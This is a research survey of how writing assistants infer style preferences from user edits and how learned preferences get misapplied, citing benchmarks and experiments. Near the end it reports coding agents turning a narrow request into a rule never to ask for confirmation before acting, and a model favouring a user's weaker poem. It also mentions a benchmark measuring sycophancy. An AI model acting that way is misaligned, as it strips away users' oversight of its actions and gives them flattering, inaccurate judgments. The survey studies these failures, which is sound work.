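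Overwatch learns from two recordings like this one that the new input has the same type as the property and the same name in lower case, so it can write the second and third edits once the programmer has made the first. In a third recording, a programmer adds a property called `Cost` but names the input `val` and gives it a different type. The narrowest pattern that fits all three recordings still has the three steps, but it no longer links the names or the types. This pattern is correct but useless, because the assistant can't use it to determine the input's name or type.

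Overwatch deals with this by building many patterns, some from a few similar recordings and some from larger groups, and keeping those that predict best. On recordings from 12 professional developers, its predictions of the next edit had a precision of 78%, but predicting the next edit is a different task from carrying one change through a whole file.

An assistant for prose could run into the same trouble. Suppose the user with the report makes a third edit that turns an active sentence into a passive one, because the original put the emphasis in the wrong place. The only rule about voice that fits all three edits might be "switch the voice", which is clearly wrong. The assistant would do better to treat the third edit as an exception.

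### Asking why the user chose this example

Another way to choose between rules, called pragmatic synthesis, is to ask which examples a cooperative user would have given for each. Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, explain it with three cartoon faces: one bare, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. If someone says "glasses", most listeners will pick the face with only glasses, because a speaker who meant the face with the hat would have said "hat".

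The calculation has three steps:

1. A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each of the two faces with glasses a probability of 1/2. One who hears "hat" is certain.
2. A cooperative speaker chooses words in proportion to how well they would work on that literal listener. For the face with only glasses, "glasses" is the only option. For the face with both, "hat" works twice as well, so the speaker says "hat" with probability 2/3 and "glasses" with probability 1/3.
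3. A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" compares the speaker's probabilities for the two faces, which are 1 and 1/3. The face with only glasses therefore gets 3/4.

The same steps can rank programs without any handwritten preferences, with programs in place of the faces and examples in place of the words. Rule D in the report, which shortens every sentence, would rank lower under this method because a cooperative user who wanted D would probably have shortened at least one sentence that was already active and free of wordy phrases.

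Vaithilingam and colleagues tested the idea on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. They asked 30 people, mostly graduate students, to each communicate four target patterns to two "robots" through example strings. One robot reasoned pragmatically, and the other picked at random among the patterns that fit the examples. Half the participants could give only strings that matched the target, while the other half could also give strings that didn't.

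| Examples allowed | Pragmatic robot | Random robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching strings only | 57 of 60 tasks | 29 of 60 tasks |
| Matching and non-matching strings | 59 of 60 tasks | 58 of 60 tasks |

Participants needed a median of two examples per task with the pragmatic robot and five with the other. The large gap in the first row arises because matching strings can't rule out a pattern that is too broad, such as one that accepts every string, and some participants ran out of strings to try. The pragmatic robot could still treat such a pattern as less likely, since someone who meant "any string" would probably have offered more varied examples.

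The comparison somewhat overstates the pragmatic robot's advantage, because picking at random is a weak alternative and the researchers didn't test a ranking like FlashFill's. They couldn't use the usual preference for the shortest program, because it would have chosen the accept-everything pattern every time. The experiment also used only 350 patterns, and strings of at most ten digits, all 0s and 1s. The method compares every pattern with every possible example, which is impossible when the rules are about English prose.

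The participants also knew they were teaching a robot. For someone just fixing a report, the literal assumption still seems like the safer default.

### Language models as programming-by-example systems

A language model can write its programs in a general language such as Python, so it doesn't need FlashFill's small set of operations. It can also recognize "NY" as short for "New York", while FlashFill could learn this only as a fixed replacement.

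Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, found that the models of the time were poor at programming by example without special training. They then trained an open model with 33 billion parameters on artificial examples. It solved 82% of a set of difficult text-editing problems, compared with 33% for Excel's version of FlashFill. The model almost never got a program right on the first try, so it had to write tens or hundreds. The system threw out any that contradicted the examples and picked one of the rest at random.

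In 88% of the problems, at least one of the model's programs was completely correct. So in about 6% of problems, the system had a correct program but chose a wrong one that fit the examples just as well. A smaller model scored 76% after training on similar problems, but only 59% after training on an easier collection.

By the following year, a general-purpose model could do well without such training. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) asked GPT-4o to write programs that rearrange tables and measured how much of each resulting table was right. GPT-4o averaged 79.7%, compared with 57.1% and 47.3% for two traditional systems. Trying one of the traditional systems first and using GPT-4o only when that system failed raised the average to 86.3%.

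Ambiguous examples still caused errors. In one task, the program had to collect the last entry of each row, and the second column of the example happened to contain the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. GPT-4o treated these as list positions, and its program crashed on a table where the column contained 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. In another task, which asked for the years in which authors had died, its program interpreted "2-Dec-65" as 2065, though a person would have known that a death year can't be in the future.

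*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses a language model to supply the prior probability of each rule. The system samples programs from the model, discards those that contradict the examples, and groups the rest by their outputs on a set of test inputs. It then asks for the correct output on inputs where the groups' outputs differ, and stops when one group holds more than half of the probability.

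In a test on 1,114 Python functions with their names hidden, the method beat the same model working alone for five of six open models, and the best accuracy rose from 30% to 42%. But all six models were overconfident. The group with the highest initial probability was correct much less often than that probability implied, so the system often settled on a wrong program early.

These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and the best models of late 2026 would presumably score much higher. But a stronger model still has to choose among programs that fit the examples equally well, and it can choose better only if it predicts more accurately what people usually want.

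Other systems predict the user's next actions directly, without generating a program. In *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (Agrawal, Le and colleagues, 2026), language models do this from a history of recent actions. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode saved a simulated user 33% of the actions needed to build a spreadsheet. When the simulated user also accepted low-precision suggestions, the work grew by 19%. This approach is flexible, but it produces no rule that anyone could read or run again.

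### What the guarantees cover

FlashFill and REVISAR both guarantee that the rule they return reproduces every example it was built from. A system that has a language model write programs can give the same guarantee by running each program on the examples. The rule also always gives the same output for the same input, so a user who finds one wrong result can look for others like it. Neither property guarantees correct results on cases the user hasn't shown. Program 1, for example, reproduces "J. Smith" but will always turn MacDonald's initial into D.

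Parts of the report could benefit from such a rule. "In order to" and "prior to" are fixed phrases, so a short program could replace them everywhere outside quotation marks without changing any other words.

It's much harder to write a program for "sound less defensive". Suppose the user makes these two edits:

- "We believe our sample was entirely adequate, whatever critics may claim" becomes "The sample was adequate".
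- "It was hardly our fault that the supplier delivered late" becomes "The supplier delivered late".

A program would need a way to tell which sentences are defensive, and no pattern of characters or grammar can identify them. For example, "We did not exceed the budget" is defensive in a reply to a complaint but a plain fact in an annual summary.

Checking candidate rules against the examples doesn't work either. A system that requires rules to reproduce the user's exact words would reject a rule that rewrote the first sentence as "Our sample was adequate," even though that rewrite is just as good as the user's. It would also accept a program that had only memorized the two edits.

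*ValiAssist* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a system for teaching. When an instructor revises one piece of AI-written feedback on a student's program, the system infers a rule for revising the feedback on other students' work. The revision shows what to change but not when to make the same change again. A language model has to evaluate whether the rule's condition holds for each student's program, and no formal check can confirm the result, so the system has the instructor inspect the cases where the rule would apply.

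## How do language models infer a preference from edits?

A language model can describe preferences that no short program could express. It might infer the rule "state findings plainly, without self-justification" from the two edits that cut defensive phrasing, then follow it in the next draft. But it still has to guess which rule the user had in mind.

Researchers have tried three ways of getting from a user's edits to better drafts:

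- The assistant can put past edits in the prompt, as pairs of texts before and after, and let the model imitate them.
- It can have the model write a preference description, a statement in ordinary words such as "active voice, no wordy phrases", and put only that in the prompt.
- Its developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on a log of drafts and edits.

Including past edits in the prompt preserves every detail but makes the prompt long. A description of the preference is short, and the user can read and correct it. Fine-tuning usually takes thousands of edits. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* gives two reasons not to fine-tune a model for each user: it is expensive, and the model may then fail safety tests that it passed before release.

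The studies in this section are about future drafts, so the assistant doesn't have to search for places to change. Most of them measure how much the user has to edit the next draft. That depends on how well the assistant infers the preference and how well it follows it, and the two are hard to measure separately.

### CIPHER step by step

Gao and colleagues set up the problem as a series of rounds, in a framework called PRELUDE. In each round, the user supplies a document, the assistant drafts something from it, and the user edits the draft to suit a preference the assistant can't see. The goal is to minimize the total edit distance between the assistant's drafts and the user's versions over all rounds, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).

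Their algorithm, CIPHER, starts with an empty memory and does the following in each round:

1. Read the new document and turn it into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar documents get similar lists.
2. Retrieve the *k* past documents whose vectors are most similar to the new one, along with the preference description stored for each. The tests used *k* = 1 and *k* = 5.
3. Merge the descriptions, if there are several, by asking the language model for a short phrase with the most common preferences. In the first round there is nothing to retrieve, so the description is blank.
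4. Draft the text, with the merged description in the prompt.
5. Observe the user's edit and record the edit distance.
6. Explain the edit. If the distance is above a small threshold, ask the model what the change shows about the user's general preferences in style and formatting. If it is below the threshold, keep the description from step 3.
7. Store the new document's vector with the description from step 6.

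Without the threshold in step 6, the model would have to explain the edit even when the user changed almost nothing, and it would infer that the user has no preference when in fact the description worked. But CIPHER also stores the description again if the user never read the draft, so a wrong description can influence later drafts.

The merging in step 3 works roughly like a vote. Suppose the three retrieved descriptions are "concise, active voice", "concise, plain words" and "concise, friendly". The merged phrase will probably be "concise", and the preference for the active voice will disappear, even if the user cared about it most.

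### The 2024 test

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER for 200 rounds on each of two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes. GPT-4 both wrote the drafts and simulated the user, so the results are preliminary.

The simulated user's preference depended on where the document came from. A summary of a Wikipedia page had to be brief, with parallel bullet points, while a summary of a news article had to be a playful story for young children. The assistant didn't know the source. In each round, the simulated user first judged whether the draft matched the preference, and edited it only if it didn't. The researchers added this check because GPT-4 always changed something when they asked it directly to revise a draft.

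The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs.

| What the assistant drafted from | Summaries | Emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, from all edits so far | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same five edits, with the model explaining them before it drafts | 40,747 | 24,292 |
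| CIPHER, merging five descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER's user had to change about 165 tokens per summary, compared with 241 without learning and 33 when the assistant knew the true preference. CIPHER closed about 37% of the gap between those two baselines on summaries, and about 72% on emails. With another method of computing the vectors, the total number of tokens changed fell further on emails, to 8,391, but rose on summaries, to 35,811. CIPHER used about 300,000 input and output tokens per run on summaries, compared with 800,000 for putting past edits in the prompt.

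On summaries, using one description of the user's preference for every document was worse than learning nothing. That description was closer to the right preference than to the other four in only about 22% of rounds, and guessing would achieve 20%. Gao and colleagues suggest that a description pushes the model further toward one style than it would go without one. If the user wants bullet points, a neutral summary of a Wikipedia page needs some work, but a bedtime story about the same page needs a complete rewrite.

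Yet a single description did reduce editing on emails, perhaps because the wrong style matters less in an email than in a summary. Two of the four email preferences called for a casual or informal tone and the other two for a professional one, so one description could partly suit many emails. The five summary preferences included a children's story, bullet points, a tweet and a list of questions and answers, and a draft in one of these formats is little use to someone who wants another. The paper points out that the descriptions were more accurate for emails, at 24% to 26%, but this is a less likely explanation because guessing among the four kinds of email would achieve 25%.

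CIPHER's success with emails is harder to explain. When it looked for similar documents, 76% of the summaries it retrieved came from the right source, but only 25% of the emails did, no better than chance. So the large improvement on emails can't have come from recognizing what kind of email the user was writing. It may have come from step 6, which stores a description again whenever it leads to an acceptable draft, so descriptions that suit many emails gradually fill the memory. The researchers didn't test this.

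The descriptions were reasonable but vague. For Reddit posts, the simulated user wanted the story told in the second person. In a sample of descriptions from one run, the one from round 14 included only "concise and coherent storytelling", but the second person had appeared by round 102. For paper abstracts, the user wanted something like a tweet with emojis. CIPHER had inferred the emojis by round 20, but it also inferred bullet points, which may have spread from the Wikipedia summaries and were still in the description in round 193.

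Gao and colleagues found that the most common failure on summaries was in explaining the edit. The model often left "brief" or "short sentences" out of its description of the user's preference, even when the edits clearly showed it. Merging retrieved descriptions also made them more general. If some included "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative", the merged description often dropped the second person.

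The researchers also ran two small checks with people. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one written from past edits. Three others edited 20 drafts, changing an average of 211 tokens in total in CIPHER's drafts and 98 in drafts written from the true preference. But the researchers told everyone which style to prefer, so these checks don't show whether CIPHER can learn what a person actually wants.

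### The same idea with real people

In June 2026, Felix Gröner and Erin Chiou published a comparison of simulated and real users, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. They used GPT-4o to summarize short Wikipedia articles under three conditions:

- The assistant learned nothing.
- The assistant had up to five of the user's previous edits in its prompt.
- The assistant kept a running list of preferences, which it updated after every edit.

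Each user always wrote for the same audience, such as children watching TV or busy managers. Gröner and Chiou therefore left out CIPHER's retrieval step, which is meant for preferences that change with the document.

With simulated users, both kinds of learning beat no learning after a single edit. The drafts did not improve further in the rest of the 20 rounds.

The results with people were very different. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people to edit ten summaries each, and 64 finished. They excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who made no changes to the first summary, which left 30. Between the first summary and the last, the drafts got significantly closer in meaning to the users' edited versions for the eight people whose model used the running list. They got no closer for the nine whose model didn't learn from edits or the 13 whose model had past edits in its prompt.

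Gröner and Chiou don't trust that one improvement. Everyone left in the running-list group seemed to be cutting sentences and rephrasing little or nothing. This version of the assistant was also slower, because it had to update the list after each edit, and this group lost the most people to exclusions. The delays may have tired people out or driven away those who cared most about the task. Tired people make fewer edits, which makes the drafts look better than they are.

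Including the 16 people who hadn't changed the first summary didn't alter the conclusion. But adding people who barely edit can't show whether the improvement was real.

Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither kind of learning helped enough to justify the extra computation. The evidence is too thin to rule out a benefit, since groups of eight to 13 people could easily miss a moderate one. It is stronger evidence that simulated users are easier to learn from. For the children's audience, the edited summaries differed as follows:

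| | Simulated users | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 157 | 88 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 76.8 | 63.6 |
| Share of words that were distinct | 66% | 75% |

GPT-4o's edits were more extreme than people's and more consistent from one summary to the next. People often just deleted a sentence or two. Inferring a preference from a deletion is much harder than inferring it from a complete rewrite in the desired style, so the 2024 test probably overstates how much editing CIPHER would have saved real users.

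In one example from the running-list condition, GPT-4o inferred 11 preferences from a single edit. A participant writing for children had cut a summary of Google's NotebookLM, a research tool, from four sentences to two. The inferred preferences included less passive voice, consistent use of the present tense, no imagery and a "straightforward and factual tone", although the instructions had told the participant to make the summary exciting and fun to listen to.

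The prompt probably encouraged this. It listed 13 features for the model to consider, including imagery, tense and passive voice, and asked for preferences based on changes the user had made "or not made". So the model could treat the lack of imagery in a quick edit as a deliberate choice. The model also inferred a preference for less passive voice, although the participant had mostly just removed the sentences that contained it.

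Even a correct description of an edit can be useless. In one case GPT-4o noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries didn't get shorter. A target length, such as "about 50 words", would have been more useful, because the model that wrote the next draft had no information about what "shortened" was relative to.

The study also raises doubts about edit distance as a measure of success. Participants rated each draft's suitability for the audience before editing it, and these ratings correlated only weakly with edit distance (−0.32). Some people edit drafts they consider good, and others leave drafts they consider poor.

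The experiment used one model, which was already old when the study appeared, and one task. Participants edited for assigned audiences rather than their own readers, with instructions not to spend too long on each summary. Someone preparing a report for their own board would probably edit more carefully, which would give an assistant more to learn from.

### Fine-tuning on edits

A company whose assistant has many users may have logged thousands of edits, enough to fine-tune a model. Misra and colleagues analyze three ways to use these edits. Suppose an assistant drafts "The survey was conducted by the field team in order to measure demand", and a busy user deletes only "in order".

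- The edited sentence can serve as a target, which the model learns to reproduce. It learns to drop "in order", but it also learns to keep the passive.
- The edited sentence can serve as the better of a pair. The model learns to favor it over the original draft. Both versions are passive, so the comparison gives the model no particular reason to keep the passive.
- The edit distance can serve as a cost. The user deleted two words out of 13, so the model learns that the draft was nearly right.

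The analysis shows that if users often stop editing early like this, training on targets can leave some error no matter how many edits the company collects, unless the model's drafts were already close to ideal.

Training on pairs avoids this problem but assumes that edits tend to be improvements. To make this precise, Misra and colleagues imagine an ideal assistant and assume that, for any two versions A and B of a text,

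P(user changes A to B) ÷ P(user changes B to A) = P(ideal assistant writes B) ÷ P(ideal assistant writes A)

If the ideal assistant is four times as likely to write B as A, then users who receive A change it to B four times as often as users who receive B change it to A. Inferring preferences from this ratio could mislead the model when an edit improves the text for a reason that isn't in the prompt, such as a lab result that only the doctor knew. The log of edits also has to cover enough different kinds of text for the comparisons to be informative.

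To train on the amount of editing, the company first builds a second model that predicts how much a user would edit any given draft. It then trains the assistant to write drafts that the second model predicts will need little editing. The second model may underestimate the editing needed for drafts unlike any in the log, and the assistant would then learn to write those drafts. In their analysis, Misra and colleagues guard against this by assuming the largest amount of editing that is consistent with the log. That is impractical to compute, so they didn't test this method.

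They did test the other two, again with simulated users. The assistant was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. The edits came from either "strong" users, who applied all their preferences every time, or "weak" users, who applied only some. The final test always used strong users. The table shows edit distance divided by draft length, so lower is better.

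| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Targets | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Targets and pairs together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the analysis predicted, training on targets helped much less when users had made only some of the changes they wanted. On summaries, it reduced editing a lot with strong users' edits but hardly at all with weak users' edits. Training on pairs worked better with weak users' edits, but with strong users' edits it made summaries worse than no training did. Models trained on pairs also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring.

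A model trained on both targets and pairs needed less than half as much editing on summaries as a model trained on either alone. But with weak users' emails, it was no better than an untrained model.

The last row avoids choosing a method in advance. The assistant keeps all three trained models and tries each of them once. After that, it picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − *α* × √(log *t* ÷ *n*)

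where *t* is the current round, *n* is how often it has used that model, and *α* sets how much to explore. A model it has rarely used gets a larger deduction and therefore another chance. Switching was never the best method in any column, because the assistant spends some rounds on the worse models, but it was never far behind. Its worst shortfall from the best method averaged 0.159, almost the same as the 0.161 for training on targets and pairs together. Both were far better than training on targets alone (0.577) or pairs alone (0.870).

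A user who has edited two sentences can't provide 10,000 examples for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes more sense for preferences that many users share, such as a company's house style. An individual user's preferences can go in the prompt.

### Which edits to learn from

All of these methods can infer a false preference from an edit that wasn't about style. Jeong and colleagues split each revision of a clinical note into single edits and have a language model label them. Their system then undoes the edits that add facts the assistant had no access to, and trains on what remains.

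After training on all the simulated edits, one model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Filtering the edits first largely prevented such losses. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight cases, the original model's summary was better supported by the patient's records than that of the model trained on all the edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine.

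Jeong and colleagues also tried to remove edits that reflected one doctor's personal taste. A writing assistant should keep such edits, but it must also be able to recognize them. The language model's labels matched the experts' majority view on only 13 of 25 edits, and the three experts who judged each edit all agreed on just 16.

It may be easier to separate style from content. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that helps people organize seminars by email. When the user edits a draft, the assistant first judges whether the edit concerns format or style, and it doesn't learn from edits to content, such as a specific date. Suppose an organizer changes the date format in an invitation and adds that their advisor recommended the speaker. The assistant should use the new date format in the next invitation, but it shouldn't tell every speaker that the advisor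 recommended them.

DoubleAgents also records less than CIPHER. It prompts the model to summarize what the user changed and when, without inferring motives. For example, the summary might include that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" in a first email about available dates. The model that writes the next email then has to judge whether the change suits the new recipient. The assistant still has to guess how broadly the edit applies, but it does so later, when it has more information about the new situation.

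Ten people used the system on two consecutive days. Their average effort rating fell from 3.20 to 1.88 out of 7, which narrowly missed statistical significance. One participant reported making fewer edits because the assistant had picked up their style. But the system also learned explicit rules and email templates, and participants had more practice by the second day, so these may have contributed to the drop. Long and colleagues didn't test the separation of style from content by itself. That separation would also miss lasting preferences about content, such as always giving the sample size when reporting a survey.

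In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to make this decision case by case. Their system, SkillGrain, works from written feedback instead of edits. It splits the feedback into single rules, labels each as reusable or specific to the current request, and saves only the reusable ones. Training rewards the model for saving the right preferences and for leaving out details of the current request. The second part of the reward halves with each such detail the model saves.

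Prompting an untrained model to do the same sorting did not reliably help. On a 100-point scale, two of the three models tested scored lower with this prompting than with no saved rules, and the third scored only 0.2 points higher. SkillGrain scored 10 to 12 points above the untrained models with no saved rules, but most of that gain came from training the models to write better responses. It scored about two points higher than models trained only to write responses.

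The models were small, with at most four billion parameters, and the feedback was simulated. A larger model might sort feedback better from a prompt alone. The scores covered only a few things a program can count, such as length, the use of "I" and "we", and details carried over from earlier requests, so they don't show whether SkillGrain can learn a preference as subtle as sounding less defensive.

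## How often is a learned preference applied where it does not belong?

An assistant that learned "active voice, no wordy phrases" from the board report has to judge whether the rule applies to each new draft, such as a staff memo or a methods section for a journal that expects the passive. It can also apply a preference to writing meant for a different reader, or keep using it after the user no longer wants it.

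### Feedback that spread to other prompts

In 2024, researchers at Stanford measured this error for feedback that users give in words. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, gave a small language model instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" and checked whether its other answers changed too. They used 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for only some situations, and tested each one on three sets of prompts. One piece of feedback asked for code without explanations in reply to specific Python coding questions:

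| Set | Example prompt | Wanted result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python" | Code only |
| Near scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Same kind of answer as before |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Same kind of answer as before |

Near-scope prompts are the hard ones because they share words or a topic with the feedback. A model can avoid applying the preference to the question about the Haitian revolution simply because that question has nothing to do with Python. To get the question about Julia right, it has to recognize that the person doesn't want any code. The journal's methods section is a near-scope case for the board report's rule, since both are formal prose about how somebody did some work.

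The researchers' method, C3PO, trains the model on examples from all three sets. GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection. The original model answers all of them, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimizes

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ × L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near scope)

The first term teaches the model to prefer the revised answers. For each in-scope prompt it equals −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where *r*⁺ is the logarithm of the ratio of the revised answer's current probability to its probability when training began, *r*⁻ is the same for the original answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original.

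The other two terms equal −log of the probability that the model gives its original answer to an out-of-scope or near-scope prompt. They grow as that answer becomes less likely, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily the terms are weighted.

The table shows how much better the model followed the feedback in scope, and how much its behavior changed on the other two sets. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Method | Improvement in scope | Change elsewhere |
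| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on the first term only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO reduced overgeneralization by 30%. Where the feedback did not apply, C3PO changed the model's behavior by 0.353 less than putting the feedback in the prompt did. That is a 70% reduction, so the 30% seems to be a rough figure for the absolute drop. The model also followed the feedback less well where it did apply. Using a stricter constraint to preserve the probabilities of all possible next words on the other prompts made the model much worse at following the feedback.

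### Other questions, readers and circumstances

The model in that study had only seven billion parameters and would now count as very weak. But newer models with a memory of the user make the same kind of error. *OP-Bench*, by Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), has 1,700 test items based on long conversations with 20 users. It covers three problems:

- Irrelevance (418 items) means bringing up the user's tastes when the question doesn't call for them.
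- Repetition (882 items) means giving very similar answers to different questions.
- Sycophancy (400 items) means agreeing with the user about false facts, invented memories or moral disputes.

Only irrelevance is clearly a scope error. Some of its questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, while others are bait that looks related to them. The researchers compared a model without memory to four memory systems. The simplest, RAG, looks up relevant records of past conversations. Mem0 stores extracted facts, and MemU and MemOS build more elaborate summaries or profiles. These are the scores for GPT-4o-mini out of 100, where higher is better:

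| Memory | Unrelated questions | Bait questions | Average of the three categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 83.1 |
| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 40.5 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 41.9 |

These are quality scores, so 59.0 doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong. Across all the models tested, adding memory lowered the average score by 26% to 61%. Scores without memory were near-perfect because the models had no record of the user's tastes to bring up. In a separate test, MemOS was much better than RAG at recalling facts about the user, so choosing RAG for its fewer intrusions would mean accepting worse recall.

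Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems retrieved entries even when no stored entry was relevant. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences about style, which are closer to what an assistant would learn from edits. It gave models the profiles of ten users, each with five preferences such as a humorous tone or bold formatting, and asked for messages in 39 formal situations. Human annotators decided which preferences suited each situation. For example, a message to the tax office about a discrepancy could use bold text but not jokes.

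| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, after a warning in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

The warning was to use only the preferences that suited the task. Yoon and colleagues stress that it didn't eliminate the errors. But it removed 85% of Gemini's errors, and none of the four models lost more than four percentage points on suitable preferences, which seems like a good trade.

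A stricter prompt helped less in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a newer and harder test with 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user's preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide only one of the two answers. For example, one user insists on single-origin coffee poured by hand and wants advice on what to get at a market. In the first situation they can afford it, and in the second their wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 recommended hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but in the second it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

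The eight models, which included GPT-6 Astra, used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%. A stricter prompt lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate of using the preference both times from 71% to 54%. The test may be a little harsh, since someone that particular about coffee might well prefer to wait. It also leaves out answers that covered both possibilities, such as "choose X if alone, but Y with company", which a user might find helpful.

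A filter that checks whether a preference is on topic wouldn't help much here. One such filter correctly marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs, because coffee is the topic both times.

The models did much better when they only had to choose among four prepared replies. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations in 66% of pairs, but wrote two suitable answers in only 9%. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) investigates a similar difference in open models with up to 31 billion parameters. Gemma 4 rejected 99% of the unsuitable *BenchPreS* preferences when asked only to decide which preferences applied. When asked to write the message, it followed the same unsuitable preferences strongly, at 9.4 on a 10-point scale.

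Jang and colleagues found that just announcing that an answer would follow made models more inclined to apply preferences, although they could still tell suitable from unsuitable ones. Having Gemma list its decisions before writing lowered the 9.4 to 1.8, but Gemma then accepted only 64% of the suitable preferences, compared with 88% when deciding was its only task. So an assistant should probably decide which preferences apply in a separate request, and give only those to the model that writes the draft.

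These rates don't show how often everyday drafts go wrong, because the test deliberately uses situations where a preference doesn't fit. Suppose a user who likes jokes sends 90 e-mails to friends and ten to officials. At GPT-5.2's rates without the warning, the assistant would put jokes in about 78 of the e-mails to friends and four of those to officials. Its precision would be 95%, even though about 40% of the e-mails to officials would contain jokes.

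### Preferences that expire

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants stop using a preference when it no longer holds. Its 200 artificial users have histories built from more than a million real social-media interactions, with messages, calendars and chatbot sessions added. Some of the users' interests were temporary, such as planning a cruise.

When a temporary interest had ended, GPT-5.5 still relied on it in 25.7% of cases if it worked from a written summary of the user, and in 51.4% if it used Mem0. Coding agents that could search the whole history relied on the outdated interest in 37% to 40% of cases. They could find the old evidence but couldn't tell from finding it whether it was still relevant.

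Jiang and colleagues also tested whether assistants could leave personal information out of answers that didn't need it. Replacing the full history with a written summary lowered GPT-5.5's score from 75.4% to 71.0%, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 57.0% to 69.9%. With the full history, Gemini did especially badly on private matters such as a divorce or an illness. It revealed them in 36.6% of the answers in that part of the test, compared with 6.5% when it used a summary. When the researchers swapped the summaries, both models did better with the one GPT-5.5 had written. Using a summary can therefore make this error more or less common, depending on which model writes it and which model reads it.

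Jiang and colleagues tracked interests over time and found that 77% kept being reinforced and only 13% faded. Style preferences probably last longer than interest in a cruise, so deleting every rule after a few months would discard mostly good ones.

### What changes when the preference comes from edits

None of these studies tested preferences learned from edits. The preferences were supplied as statements or learned from conversations or activity such as likes and skipped posts. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how often an assistant applies a preference learned from edits where it does not belong.

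Misra and colleagues came close to measuring how often this happens, because their simulated users wanted different styles for articles from different sources. But they measured edit distance, which doesn't separate misapplied preferences from other errors. In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, each person wrote for only one audience, so the assistant couldn't confuse one audience's preferences with another's. The strongest hint comes from the 2024 test of CIPHER, where using one description of the user's preferences for every kind of summary led to more editing than learning no preferences at all.

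A preference description that an assistant infers from edits enters the prompt as a sentence, just like a stated preference, so a model will probably misapply it at least as often. The description is also less likely to have the right scope, because the user's change to the sentence about the survey doesn't specify a task or a reader, as "emails to my boss" does.

C3PO's in-scope training examples are before-and-after pairs, much like edits, so the user's own two edits could serve as examples. But GPT-4 can write C3PO's near-scope prompts only because the feedback specifies where it applies. With the board report, GPT-4 would first have to guess whether the rule covers board reports, all reports or everything the user writes.

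### What to store with a rule

An assistant can make a user's request too broad when it writes the request down as a rule. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had users tell coding agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents then wrote notes for later sessions. One agent turned the request into a rule never to ask for confirmation before taking actions. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said.

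Notes can also affect how an assistant judges writing. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told that the user had written the weaker of two poems, it preferred that poem 21% of the time. The rate rose to 55% when the model also had notes resulting from the user's request for kindness during a painful time.

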